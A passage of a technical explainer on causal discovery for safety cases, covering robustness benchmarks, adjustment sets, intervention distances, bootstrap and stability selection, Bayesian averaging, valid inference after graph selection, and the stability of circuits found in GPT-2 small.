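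Their other assumption, the k-constraint, allows weak arrows. It requires the correlation between two linked variables to be at least k times the strength of the arrow, whatever else the analyst conditions on. If a rule like this held for the driving mode with k = 0.1, an effect of 0.72 would produce a correlation of at least 0.072, and about 1,500 trips would give an 80% chance of detecting it. However, the algorithm must return "no conclusion" more often under this assumption.

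Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, weaken the requirement further by applying it only where three variables are all linked to one another. They accept that strong faithfulness is likely to be false when there are many variables, and say it is unclear whether their weaker version is much more likely to be true. An engineer can't get a value for k or λ from the data, because a near-cancellation looks the same as no effect, and so has to defend any of these assumptions with knowledge of the system.

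### Breaking the assumptions on purpose

Benchmarks can measure how much damage a false assumption does. Yi and colleagues tested eight violations of assumptions, including standardising the data, in over 70,000 experiments with 2,000 records per data set. One of their measures counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph gives the wrong answer about the effect of an intervention. Ten variables make 90 such pairs, and the table shows the average number wrong.

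| Method | Assumptions mostly hold | Hidden common causes | Measurement error | Nonlinear equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 1.8 | 9.5 | 19.6 | 58.3 |
| GOLEM | 0.4 | 14.2 | 43.1 | 52.7 |
| PC | 40.9 | 58.1 | 48.0 | 64.9 |
| GES | 32.0 | 42.6 | 46.2 | 57.8 |
| Random graph | 57.9 | 67.8 | 60.4 | 63.6 |

Yi and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that methods based on numerical optimisation, such as NOTEARS, are robust to everything except rescaling. With nonlinear equations, the linear version of NOTEARS was barely better than a random graph. Its good results with hidden common causes came from data in their original units, where simply sorting the variables by variance also worked well. More records would not necessarily help, because measurement error can make the noise unequal, and the least-squares score relies on equal noise.

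Two benchmarks from 2026 use time series, which are closer to driving logs. One of them, *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 methods under eight assumption violations, in over 110,000 runs on systems of 10 or 15 variables. No method was always best, but deep-learning methods, which use neural networks to predict each variable from the past of the others, did best in most scenarios. The main conclusions were the same for series of 500 and 1,000 time steps.

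Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026), in *TCD-Arena*, tested ten methods on 33 violations, each at five levels of severity, in about 30 million runs, and reached a different ranking. VARLiNGAM, a time-series version of LiNGAM, was the most robust for effects that take at least one time step. For effects within a single step, it did much worse than DYNOTEARS, a relative of NOTEARS. GVAR, a linear regression on past values, did best when the task was only to find which variables affect which, regardless of the delay.

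The benchmarks disagree partly because TCD-Arena leaves out the four deep-learning methods that did well in CausalCompass. Their simulated systems also differ. CausalCompass takes half of its baseline data from a chaotic model of the atmosphere, while TCD-Arena uses linear equations unless the violation being tested concerns their form. An engineer needs some reason to think the real system resembles the simulated ones before adopting the best-performing method from either benchmark.

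### Choosing settings without the true graph

All three benchmarks use the true graph to help choose settings. Like Yi and colleagues, CausalCompass gives each method the best settings for each data set in its main results. Stein and colleagues more realistically use one configuration per method for all the violations, but they still pick the one with the best average score and use the true graph to set the cut-off for counting an arrow.

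They also report results without such help. The table gives the number of errors divided by the number of true arrows, for effects that take at least one time step. The last column shows the result when the analyst sets the maximum delay too short.

| Method | Best configuration | Average over configurations | Longest delay too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| VARLiNGAM | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.784 |
| GVAR | 0.424 | 0.515 | 0.782 |
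| DYNOTEARS | 0.445 | 0.507 | 0.789 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.445 | 0.634 | 0.804 |
| Plain correlation | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.814 |

NTS-NOTEARS, a nonlinear relative of DYNOTEARS, ties for third place with its best configuration but does worse than plain correlation on average. The average is more useful to an engineer who can't check the answer. Setting the longest delay too high did little harm, raising VARLiNGAM's score only to 0.429, so overestimating the delay is safer than underestimating it.

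CausalCompass repeats its comparison with one configuration per method and reaches essentially the same conclusions, but the deep-learning methods were quite sensitive to their settings on linear data. With manual cut-offs, NTS-NOTEARS performed better on standardised data in both linear and nonlinear systems, but when the true graph determined the cut-off, it did so only in the linear system. The paper warns against relying on a single estimated graph when the stakes are high.

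### Large fleets and long logs

For the driving mode, rearranging the formula for the correlation gives b = correlation − ac. A million trips determine the correlation to within about 0.002, but they do not determine ac. If engineers can argue that only one unlogged factor matters, and that it affects neither variable with a strength above 0.3, the true effect is within about 0.09 of the correlation. If the strengths could be as high as 0.9, the true effect could differ from the correlation by 0.81. Robins and colleagues mention this kind of sensitivity analysis as one option for observational data. Its result depends on what the engineers know about roads and drivers, and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

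A different kind of data would help more. If the engineers log the type of road, they can adjust for it. If they randomly assign which trips use the mode, a becomes zero and the correlation reflects only the mode's effect. Robins and colleagues confirm that uniformly consistent tests exist for randomised experiments. With c = −0.798, about 30 randomised trips would have the same chance of revealing the danger as 2.4 million logged ones.

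## When does a wrong edge change the safety conclusion?

Priors, scores, search and data can all put wrong edges into a learned graph, and few engineers can run enough experiments to remove them all. Many of these edges don't affect the claim in a safety case, but others reverse it. An engineer can often tell them apart by working out which features of the graph the claim depends on.

### How the graph decides what to adjust for

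The driving example predicted the effect of a second sensor with the adjustment formula, which averages the late-braking rates in fog and in clear weather according to how common each is. The formula gives the right answer only for some choices of Z, the variables to adjust for. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, state the rule. Z is a valid adjustment set for the effect of X on Y if

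- it leaves out every variable on a directed path from X to Y, and everything those variables affect;
- it blocks every other path between X and Y.

Z blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path. It also blocks a path with a collider if it contains neither the collider nor anything the collider affects. For the effect of dropout on late braking, fog is a valid set because it blocks the path dropout ← fog → late braking. Collision must stay out of the set because late braking affects it.

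The direct causes of X always form a valid adjustment set, unless Y is one of them, in which case X has no effect on Y. The arrows that point into X are therefore the most important part of the graph for a claim about X.

### The failed pump

D'Souza and Cheng illustrate adjustment with simulated pump data in their workflow for nuclear risk assessment. The system fails in 41.95% of cases when the pump has failed and in 5.13% when it is working, a gap of 36.8 percentage points. But harsh operating conditions make both failures more likely. Under harsh conditions, the pump fails in 37.5% of cases and the system in 27.2%, compared with 2.7% and 1.9% otherwise. After adjustment for operating conditions, the system failure rates are 21.2% with a failed pump and 6.4% with a working one, so pump failure adds only 14.9 points.

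The published figures imply that conditions are harsh in about 34% of cases. If harsh conditions account for the whole adjustment, the system failure rates in each group must be roughly these:

| | Harsh conditions | Normal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pump failed | 47% | 8% |
| Pump working | 15% | 2% |

About 88% of pump failures happen under harsh conditions, so the unadjusted rate is 0.88 × 47% + 0.12 × 8%, or about 42%. The adjustment formula instead weights the rates by how common each condition is overall, which gives 0.34 × 47% + 0.66 × 8%, or about 21%.

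Suppose an algorithm learns a graph of these three variables and makes one mistake. The analyst then adjusts for every variable that the learned graph shows as a direct cause of pump failure.

| Mistake in the graph | Analyst adjusts for | Reported effect of pump failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Harsh conditions | +14.9 points |
| Omits harsh conditions → system failure | Harsh conditions | +14.9 points |
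| Omits harsh conditions → pump failure | Nothing | +36.8 points |
| Reverses harsh conditions → pump failure | Nothing | +36.8 points |
| Reverses pump failure → system failure | Not applicable | 0 |

In the fourth row, harsh conditions appear to be a result of pump failure. An analyst who trusts the graph is right not to adjust for them, because adjusting would remove part of the effect.

The second row is safe only because the analyst routinely adjusts for direct causes. Without the arrow from harsh conditions to system failure, the graph shows no common cause, and an analyst might reasonably skip the adjustment and report 36.8 points. This could easily happen, because the fault tree that D’Souza and Cheng draw for the same system has the same gap: harsh conditions can cause a system failure only by breaking the pump.

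Whether the larger figure matters depends on the claim. The system fails in about 10.5% of all cases. Suppose engineers claim that adding a backup to keep the pumping from ever stopping would reduce this to less than 6%. The wrong graph predicts 5.1%, so the claim would be accepted even though the correct prediction is 6.4%. If the limit were 7%, the claim would hold with either graph. Overstating the effect of pump failure is cautious when estimating how bad a failure would be, but optimistic when estimating how much a backup would help.

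Estimates from real data can be just as sensitive. *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (2026) estimates the effect of player-versus-player battles from the records of 1,170 online game players. The estimate was 0.139 after adjusting for one variable and 0.043 after adjusting for the three direct causes implied by a different set of constraints on the graph.

### Two ways to count mistakes

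The usual measure of how much two graphs differ is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts the pairs of variables whose edge is missing, added or reversed. Peters and Bühlmann propose the structural intervention distance (SID), which counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph can wrongly predict the first variable's effect on the second. A pair is counted if adjusting for the first variable's direct causes in the learned graph gives the wrong effect under at least one probability distribution consistent with the true graph.

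Four variables make 12 ordered pairs. The table compares six faulty versions of the driving graph with the true one and shows what each predicts for a car whose sensor never drops out. The correct prediction is 12%.

| Mistake in the learned graph | SHD | SID | Predicted late braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds fog → collision and dropout → collision | 2 | 0 | 12% |
| Omits fog → late braking | 1 | 1 | 12% |
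| Reverses late braking → collision | 1 | 4 | 12% |
| Omits fog → dropout | 1 | 3 | 9.1% |
| Reverses dropout → late braking | 1 | 3 | 14.6% |
| Reverses fog → dropout | 1 | 6 | 9.1% |

The first graph has the most wrong edges but predicts every effect correctly, while the last has one wrong edge and predicts half of the effects incorrectly. Peters and Bühlmann prove that a single wrong edge among p variables can make at most 2(p − 1) predictions wrong, so the maximum here is six.

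SID still scores the whole graph rather than the safety claim. The graph that reverses late braking → collision has a worse SID than the graph that omits fog → dropout, but only the second gives the wrong effect for the new sensor.

The two distances can also rank algorithms differently. Peters and Bühlmann simulated 100 records from sparse graphs of 40 variables. PC came closest to the true graph by SHD, but it got 91 to 124 effects wrong on average, depending on which member of its equivalence class they used, while GES got 59 to 66 wrong.

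SID is zero exactly when the learned graph contains every true arrow, however many others it adds. *A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (2024) similarly argues that the cautious choice when estimating effects is a graph with more edges, because a model that contains the true one still gives consistent estimates. But extra arrows require adjusting for more variables, which usually takes more data, and they remove claims that one variable does not affect another. When there are hidden common causes, extra arrows can also widen the range of possible values for an effect. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), two unnecessary arrows widened this range from between 0.01 and 0.41 to between −0.35 and 0.67, so the effect no longer had to be positive.

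Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, turn SID into a family of distances, one for each way an analyst might use a graph to choose an adjustment. The user can also count only the pairs of variables of interest. For a single pair, the distance is 0 if the learned graph gives the right adjustment formula and 1 if it doesn't. An engineer doesn't know the true graph, but can treat each plausible alternative as the truth and check whether the formula would still be right.

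### A range of effects when directions are unknown

If an algorithm returns an equivalence class, the analyst can calculate the effect for every graph in it. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, introduced this method, now known as IDA. They developed it for linear relationships with Gaussian noise, but the same idea works for the driving counts:

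1. Learn the equivalence class. For the driving data it has four plain lines and eight member graphs.
2. List the possible sets of direct causes of dropout. Fog and late braking both have plain lines to it, so the options are neither, fog alone, late braking alone, or both.
3. Discard any set that would create a new collider at dropout. None does, because fog and late braking are themselves linked.
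4. Adjust for each remaining set, and report all the answers.

The predicted rate of late braking is 9.1% with no direct causes, 12% with fog as the only direct cause, and an unchanged 14.6% whenever late braking is one of the causes. Steps 2 and 3 use only the lines around one variable, so the method works on graphs with thousands of variables, where listing every member of the class would be impossible. Maathuis and colleagues prove that this shortcut finds the same distinct values as listing every member would.

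The shortcut does not show how many graphs give each value, but that count would not help much, because it does not measure how likely the value is to be right. Of the eight driving graphs, five give 14.6%, two give 9.1%, and only the true graph gives 12%.

Maathuis and colleagues wanted to choose genes for experiments, so they ranked each gene by the smallest absolute effect in its range. A safety engineer usually needs the value least favourable to the claim. The claim that late braking will stay below 15% holds for every graph in the class, so the engineer doesn't have to defend the arrows' directions, but a claim that it will stay below 13% depends on them. Knowing that fog comes before dropout is not enough to support the 13% claim, because late braking could still reach 14.6%. The engineer would also have to rule out late braking as a cause of dropout.

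IDA's range covers only uncertainty about direction. It assumes that the class is right and that there are no hidden common causes, and it leaves out sampling error. Zhao (2026), in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?*, shows that an analyst can't account for sampling error just by picking one graph and reporting its 95% confidence interval. In one four-variable example, picking the better-fitting of two graphs gave an interval that, in the worst case, contained the true effect at most 89% of the time. Keeping a default graph unless a test rejected it lowered this to 73% or less. Reporting the intervals from all the candidate graphs together restores the 95% coverage if the true graph is one of them.

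### A weak edge outside the calculation

Zhao also divides weak edges into benign and malignant ones, and the pump example illustrates the difference. Maintenance quality affects whether the pump fails. If harsh conditions do too, pump failure is a collider, where the two arrows meet, and an algorithm can use this pattern to determine which way the arrow from harsh conditions points.

If the link between harsh conditions and pump failure is very weak, an algorithm may get its direction wrong, but the mistake is benign because the raw and adjusted effects are almost the same. If this link is strong but maintenance has hardly any effect on the pump, the collider is too weak to detect. The algorithm may then reverse the arrow from harsh conditions, which raises the reported effect from 14.9 to 36.8 points. The weak edge from maintenance is therefore malignant, even though the analyst never needed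 to adjust for maintenance.

The basic test is to delete the weak edge and check whether the rest of the graph still determines the effect of X on Y. Peters and Bühlmann give a way to check this on an equivalence class. The effect is undetermined if some path from X to Y starts with an undirected edge and has no arrow pointing back towards X. Zhao's full test adds a condition for graphs that become equivalent once the edge is deleted. Zhao's proofs cover linear models with Gaussian noise.

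### One missed dependence

Edges too weak to detect can cause even larger errors if there is a hidden common cause. Cornia and Mooij (2014), in *Type-II Errors of Independence Tests Can Lead to Arbitrarily Large Errors*, study three measured variables, which could be, for example, fog thickness, sensor lag and braking delay. If we know that neither lag nor delay causes fog, and we find that fog is associated with lag, lag is associated with delay, and fog is independent of delay given lag, then under faithfulness lag and delay have no hidden common cause. The effect of lag on delay is then the slope of a line fitted to delay against lag.

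Suppose each variable has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation is 0.5 between fog and lag, 0.5 between lag and delay, and 0.251 between fog and delay. If fog and delay were independent given lag, their correlation would be 0.25. An analyst would need over 4 million records for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With fewer, the analyst will probably conclude that they are independent given lag and report an effect of 0.5.

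But the same correlations can arise if the onboard computer's load affects both lag and delay, and a direct effect of fog on delay almost exactly offsets the load's effect. The table applies Cornia and Mooij's formula to this example.

| Share of the variation in lag due to the hidden cause | Possible true effect of lag on delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 25% | −0.21 to 1.21 |
| 50% | −0.91 to 1.91 |
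| 74% | −8.1 to 9.1 |

Fog accounts for 25% of the variation in lag, and the rest comes from the hidden cause and from lag's own random noise. As that noise shrinks towards zero, the possible error grows without limit, in inverse proportion to the noise's standard deviation. An engineer who can show that the noise is large can put an upper limit on the possible error, but even in the second row the effect could be in the opposite direction.

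This is a worst case, and Cornia and Mooij leave the average error as an open question. A missed weak dependence does much less harm if the analyst already has a valid adjustment set and only wants to remove variables from it. *Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) proves that dropping variables then changes the estimate by at most ε/α. ε measures how strongly the dropped variables still depend on X, and α gets smaller as the relevant value of X gets rarer in any group, so the guarantee is weaker for rare conditions. Dropouts occur on 5% of clear drives, so an ε of 0.01 could shift the estimate by up to 20 percentage points.

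### Test the claim, not the whole graph

The practical rule is to test how sensitive the claim is, rather than trying to show that every edge is right. Pearl (2012), in *Robustness of Causal Claims*, makes the same point, noting that researchers usually want to support a few claims, not an entire model. For a claim about one effect, an engineer could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim with its limit, such as "late braking on fewer than 13% of drives with the second sensor".
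2. Find the adjustment set and the edges that determine it, including any that only fix another arrow's direction.
3. Delete or reverse each of those edges, add plausible missing ones and hidden common causes, and recalculate.
4. Record every change that pushes the result past the limit as a defeater, and look for evidence against it.

With the 13% limit, reversing dropout → late braking puts the prediction above the limit, but the order of events rules out that reversal. Omitting fog → dropout gives a wrong prediction of 9.1% but doesn't change the verdict. With the earlier limit of 10%, the same omission would change it.

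A safety analysis has to limit how strong a hidden common cause can be, because a strong enough one could explain almost any result. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) marks each doubtful assumption on the graph and sets a maximum share of cases in which it may fail. The engineer still has to justify that maximum.

A second estimate can help if it relies on different assumptions. Pearl's example is a chain with linear effects, which here would be dropout → late braking → collision. We can estimate the effect of late braking on collisions by adjusting for dropout, or by dividing the effect of dropout on collisions by its effect on late braking. A hidden common cause of late braking and collisions would bias the first estimate but not the second, so agreement between them supports the result. The effect of dropout on late braking also has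 two formulas, but both fail if dropout and late braking have a hidden common cause, so their agreement is no evidence that such a cause is absent.

### When the whole graph matters

This rule does not work for hazard searches, because there is no single claim to test. Gansch and colleagues use their perception graph to rank every triggering condition, every pair of conditions and the separate paths by which traffic affects the system. Heavy occlusion with dense traffic ranks as the worst pair, multiplying missed objects by about 32, followed by small objects with dense traffic at about 26. If a missing arrow raised the second figure by a quarter, the two pairs would swap places, and engineers might protect the system against the wrong combination first.

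The most harmful kind of mistake can also depend on how the graph is used. Extra arrows do not bias the adjustment formula, but they can make a root-cause search miss a fault. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) proves that a graph with too many arrows may explain a failure with fewer root causes, while one with too few arrows yields all the true causes and possibly some false ones. For example, an unnecessary arrow from a plant's feed unit to its reactor lets a feed fault explain abnormal reactor readings, so a separate reactor fault could go unnoticed.

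A search that finds no further hazards is even weaker evidence. An engineer who wanted to conclude that no others exist would have to justify the absence of every missing arrow that could lead to an accident, as well as the choice of variables.

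## What do repeated runs and averaging show?

A single learned graph does not show which of its edges are doubtful, so an analyst can run the algorithm many times and count how often each edge appears, or average over many graphs. The meaning of the result depends on what changes between runs. If only the records change, an edge's frequency measures sampling uncertainty, but not how much the edge depends on the score, the prior or the analyst's other choices.

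### Resampling the records

Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner (2013), in *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, a paper that dates from 1999, apply a standard statistical method called the bootstrap to learned graphs:

1. From N records, draw N at random with replacement. Some records then appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
2. Learn a graph from the new data and convert it to its equivalence class.
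3. Repeat, for example 100 times.
4. Report the share of runs in which each edge appears.

Only the records change between runs. In their experiments, the score was always BDeu with α = 5 and the search was always hill climbing with random restarts. They simulated 100 to 1,000 records from each of three known networks and found that edges appearing in a high share of runs were rarely false. Most of the mistakes were missing edges. The best threshold varied between networks. On the Alarm network, keeping edges that appeared in at least 80% of runs worked well. On a network of words in newsgroup messages, that threshold left few edges, and a 65% threshold still let in few false ones. They could not explain the difference. *Measures of Variability for Bayesian Network Graphical Structures* (2010) also notes that the right threshold depends on the data, which is a problem for an engineer who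 has no true graph to check against.

The table applies this to the 1,000 drives from the driving example. It shows how much the log score changes when we add an arrow to late braking from each of three possible causes. A positive number means the arrow appears. The figures for fog and dropout each assume that the other is already a cause.

| Possible cause of late braking | AIC | BIC | BDeu, α = 1 | BDeu, α = 10 | Share of bootstrap runs with BIC |
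|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | +51.1 | +46.2 | +45.9 | +49.6 | nearly 100% |
| Dropout | +7.2 | +2.3 | +2.1 | +6.7 | about 75% |
| Night | +0.6 | −1.8 | −2.1 | −0.5 | about 20% |

The arrow from dropout, which makes the second sensor useful, appears in the graphs learned with all four scores but is missing from about a quarter of the bootstrap runs. An analyst who keeps only arrows found in more than 85% of runs would drop it and predict that late braking stays at 14.6%, while one who sets the threshold at 70% would keep it and predict 12%. From the same runs, only the lower threshold would support a claim that late braking is below 13%.

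Resampling also makes false arrows more common, because each new data set contains the chance patterns of the original sample and adds some of its own. For two unrelated yes-or-no variables, BIC adds an arrow in 0.9% of samples of 1,000 records, but in about 6% of bootstrap runs on average.

An analyst can also count how often features other than single edges appear across runs. Friedman and colleagues recovered whether one variable causes another, directly or indirectly, more reliably than they recovered single edges. For a safety case, the most useful measure may be the share of runs in which its claim holds.

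### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw random halves of the data without replacement, which avoids repeated records. They may also vary the penalty for extra links. They keep a link if it appears in at least a share π of the runs at some penalty, with π usually between 0.6 and 0.9. The advantage over the ordinary bootstrap is a bound on the expected number of false links, E(V):

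E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p),

where p is the number of possible links and q is the average number selected from each half across all the penalties. The lane-change study's 48 variables have 1,128 possible links. With π = 0.9, the bound allows about one false link if q is 30, and four if q is 60.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 160 genes, with 12,720 possible links between them, and set it to allow at most 30 false ones. The links it kept varied little with the penalty. When they shuffled each gene's values separately, so that no real links remained, it kept very few links or none.

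The bound requires the algorithm to do no worse than random guessing, which is easy to accept. It also requires the false links to be exchangeable, which means roughly that the algorithm is equally likely to select any of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that exchangeability is a stronger assumption than one would wish, and that real data may not satisfy it. A hidden common cause breaks it. The overloaded onboard computer, for example, will produce a false link between dropout and late braking in almost every run, while most other false links will rarely appear.

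*Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) explains that a similar bound, from *Variable selection with error control* (2011), needs neither condition. But this bound limits the number of links that the algorithm rarely selects, not the number of false links, so the link due to the overloaded computer would not count as an error.

### Averaging over graphs

A Bayesian analyst keeps the records fixed and varies the graph. The posterior probability of a feature f, such as an arrow, is

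P(f | D) = Σ_G P(G | D) · f(G),

where f(G) is 1 if graph G has the feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose we compare only the driving graphs with and without the arrow from dropout to late braking, and consider them equally likely beforehand. The probability of the arrow is then 89% at α = 1 and 99.9% at α = 10. The corresponding bootstrap figure was 75%, but it answers a different question, which is how often the algorithm would select the arrow from data like these.

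With more than a few variables, there are too many graphs to add up. One shortcut is to average over the high-scoring graphs that a search happens to visit, but Friedman and colleagues warn that hill climbing visits graphs that are all much alike. The usual solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which in its simplest form works as follows:

1. Start from any graph and propose a small random change, such as adding an arrow.
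2. Accept the change if it makes the graph more probable. Otherwise accept it only some of the time, so that a graph one-tenth as probable gets accepted about one time in ten.
3. Repeat many thousands of times, and report the share of steps at which the current graph has the arrow.

The chain can take a long time to move between two good graphs if every route between them passes through bad ones. *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) lists several samplers that work with causal orders instead, beginning with one by Friedman and Koller (2003). Once the order is fixed, no loop is possible, so the program can consider each variable's causes separately and sum over all the graphs that fit that order. Ten variables have only 3.6 million orders, compared with about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs.

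Sampling orders of the variables also affects the prior over graphs. If all orders are equally probable, a graph that fits more of them gets more weight. The chain dropout → late braking → collision fits one order, while the equivalent fork, with late braking as the cause of both dropout and collision, fits two, so the fork starts out twice as probable. The data cannot correct this, because both graphs fit the data equally well. Kuipers and Moffa's 2017 sampler avoids the problem by grouping orders so that it counts each graph only once.

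*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) starts from a sample of graphs and effect sizes and estimates the probability that an effect exceeds a chosen limit, even if that probability is very small. This estimate is closer to what a safety claim needs than a list of probabilities for individual edges, but it still depends on the priors.

### Confidence sets for causal orders

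Wang and colleagues do without priors. They test causal orders and keep all those that the data do not rule out. For one order, the test works like this:

1. Predict each variable from all the variables before it.
2. Test whether the prediction errors are independent of those earlier variables, as they should be if the order is right.
3. Take the smallest p-value, allow for the number of tests, and reject the order if the result is below 0.05.

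The program saves time by rejecting an order as soon as its first few variables fail, but the method is still limited to about 20 variables. With enough records, the set contains the true order at least 95% of the time. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) describes this guarantee as pointwise, so the number of records needed can depend on the unknown truth.

The guarantee also assumes no hidden common causes and that each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. If the functions are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the test cannot distinguish right orders from wrong ones, so the set stays very large. If the test rejects every order, the assumptions are probably wrong, a problem that edge frequencies would not reveal.

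Wang and colleagues applied the method to daily stock returns for 12 industries over 1,258 days. It kept about 10,600 of the 479 million possible orders. All of these had utilities first, but they differed in much of the rest. DirectLiNGAM's single estimated order had manufacturing before chemicals, which implies that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. The 90% confidence set for that effect, which combines the results from all the orders kept, contained zero, but also the ranges 0.27 to 0.41 and 0.98 to 1.09.

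In simulations with ten variables, ordinary 80% intervals based on DirectLiNGAM's order contained the true effect only 56% to 69% of the time. Intervals that combined all the surviving orders contained it 93% to 99% of the time, but were typically two to five times as long.

### A grid of analyses

The four methods vary different things, but each leaves most of the analyst's choices alone:

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed |
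|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Records | Score, prior, search, preprocessing |
| Stability selection | Records, and sometimes the penalty | Algorithm, preprocessing |
| Posterior averaging | Graph | Records, score, priors, preprocessing |
| Confidence set of orders | Causal order | Records, form of the equations, test, preprocessing |

Averaging over α removes only one of these choices. To measure the effect of the others, the analyst has to vary them directly. A modest grid for the driving data might look like this:

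| Choice | Settings |
|---|---|
| Records | All drives; only drives before the software update |
| Definition of fog | Visibility below 100 metres; below 200 metres |
| Score and search | BIC, BDeu with α = 1 and BDeu with α = 10, each with Tabu and GES |
| Independence tests | PC-Stable with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Column order | 25 random orders for every combination |

Eight ways to learn the graph and four versions of the data give 32 combinations. The analyst runs each combination with 25 column orders, for a total of 800 runs. For score-based methods, the analyst keeps the highest-scoring graph from the 25 orders. PC-Stable has no score to compare, so the analyst marks any direction that changes between orders as undetermined. This leaves 32 graphs, one for each combination.

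The analyst can then list which links appear in all 32 graphs, which appear in some, and which appear in none. For each link that appears in only some, the report should name the setting responsible. A link that appears only when fog is defined as visibility below 200 metres raises a different question from one that appears only at α = 10. The report should also give the prediction for the safety claim under every combination of settings, since a link can appear or disappear without changing that prediction.

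A percentage would be less informative than these lists, because it depends on which settings the analyst included. Adding three more versions of BIC would raise the percentage for every link that BIC favours. The gestational diabetes study, which kept arrows found by at least four of 20 algorithms, has the same weakness. Fixing the grid before seeing any results also helps, as does leaving out settings that nobody would defend, such as α = 1,000,000.

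The bootstrap is still needed alongside the grid. The arrow from dropout to late braking appeared under all four scores in the earlier table but was missing from a quarter of the bootstrap runs. Resampling all 32 combinations 100 times would take 80,000 runs, so an analyst with limited time could resample only the combinations in which the claim comes closest to failing.

### Why a frequency is not the probability that an edge is real

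Repeating runs does not remove a bias that they all share. With 1,000 drives, the false arrow due to the overloaded computer would appear in more than 99% of bootstrap runs using BIC. An 85% threshold would keep this false arrow but drop the real one in the table above.

A bad search can also repeat its error across runs. If late braking stays in the first column of the brake-pad data, hill climbing will produce the same false link in nearly every run, however often the analyst resamples the records. The grid would reveal that the link depends on column order, because it shuffles the columns, but it would not reveal the overloaded computer, because none of its settings adds that missing variable.

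Mohsin and colleagues point out that a stable direction can also be misleading, because the data may not determine it. On their benchmark networks, between 36.5% and 49.0% of the learned links had either no direction or one that was unstable across 25 bootstrap runs. They warn that neither of their stability measures is a calibrated probability of error.

An absent link needs similar caution. If the log contains only five collisions, all 800 runs use the same five, so every run could miss a real cause.

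### Using the same records twice

Analysts often choose a graph and then use the same data to estimate the size of an effect. An arrow appears only if the association in the data is strong enough, so the estimated effects tend to be too large and their confidence intervals too narrow. Statisticians call this reuse of data double dipping, and *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) reviews ways to allow for it.

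With 1,000 records, BIC links two unrelated yes-or-no variables only if their association in the data is at least 2.63 standard errors from zero. A 95% confidence interval extends only 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for any false arrow excludes zero and the effect looks statistically significant. Ten unrelated variables form 45 pairs, so the chance of at least one false arrow is about 32% with 1,000 records and 10% with 10,000. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022), in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, found the same problem in simulations using GES. With ten unrelated variables, 95% intervals were wrong more than 5% of the time even with 10,000 records.

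Sample splitting is the simplest solution. The analyst learns the graph from one part of the data and estimates the effect from the rest. The two parts must be independent, so all the frames from one drive should go into the same part. But each step then has fewer records, which matters most when failures are rare. Splitting a log with 20 failures in half leaves about ten for each step.

Another option is to use all the records for both steps and widen the interval to allow for every graph the algorithm could have chosen. Four variables have 543 possible graphs, and dividing the 5% error rate by 543 makes the interval about twice as long. The number of graphs grows very quickly with more variables, so the intervals keep getting longer.

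Gradu and colleagues propose a correction that does not depend on the number of graphs. They add random noise to each graph's score before choosing the highest, which limits how much the choice can depend on any one record. If δ is the intended error rate, the analyst calculates the interval using the stricter rate

δ′ = (δ − γ) · exp( −nε²/2 − ε·√(n·ln(2/γ)/2) ),

where n is the number of records, a smaller ε means more noise, and γ is any number between 0 and δ. With 500 records, ε = 0.025 and the best choice of γ, a 5% error rate becomes about 1.5%, and the interval is about 25% longer. Sample splitting would give an interval of the same length by reserving about 65% of the records for the estimate, leaving only 35% for learning the graph.

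Gradu and colleagues compared the two methods at equal interval lengths by using each to choose among the true graph and four altered versions. They selected the true graph more often with added noise than with splitting in almost every test. However, adding noise requires the analyst to cap how much any single record can affect the score, and a poorly chosen cap can make the method less accurate.

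Neither method corrects a wrong graph. The interval covers the effect as the learned graph defines it, which may differ from the true effect. If the graph leaves out the arrow from fog to dropout, a valid interval will centre on the wrong prediction of 9.1%.

### Circuits inside neural networks

AI researchers face a similar problem when they look for circuits, which are small parts of a neural network that account for a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A circuit is a causal graph, but researchers can change the signal along any connection and measure how the output changes, so they do not have to infer the graph from passive records. They average the effects over many inputs and keep the most important connections.

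Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects of connections in GPT-2 small, a small language model, vary across inputs. Even when they calculated the effects exactly, the standard deviation for a typical connection was about half the mean. With a common fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

They then ran the whole procedure on 100 bootstrap data sets for each of three models and three tasks. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

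| What changed between runs | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling of the inputs | 0.561 |
| New inputs of the same kind | 0.790 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Changing the settings could have a much larger effect. In one task, the model had to give a year later than the one in the prompt. Two configurations produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the circuits had almost the same error rates in reproducing the model's answers, 19% and 20%, so an engineer who checked only those rates would have had little reason to prefer either circuit.

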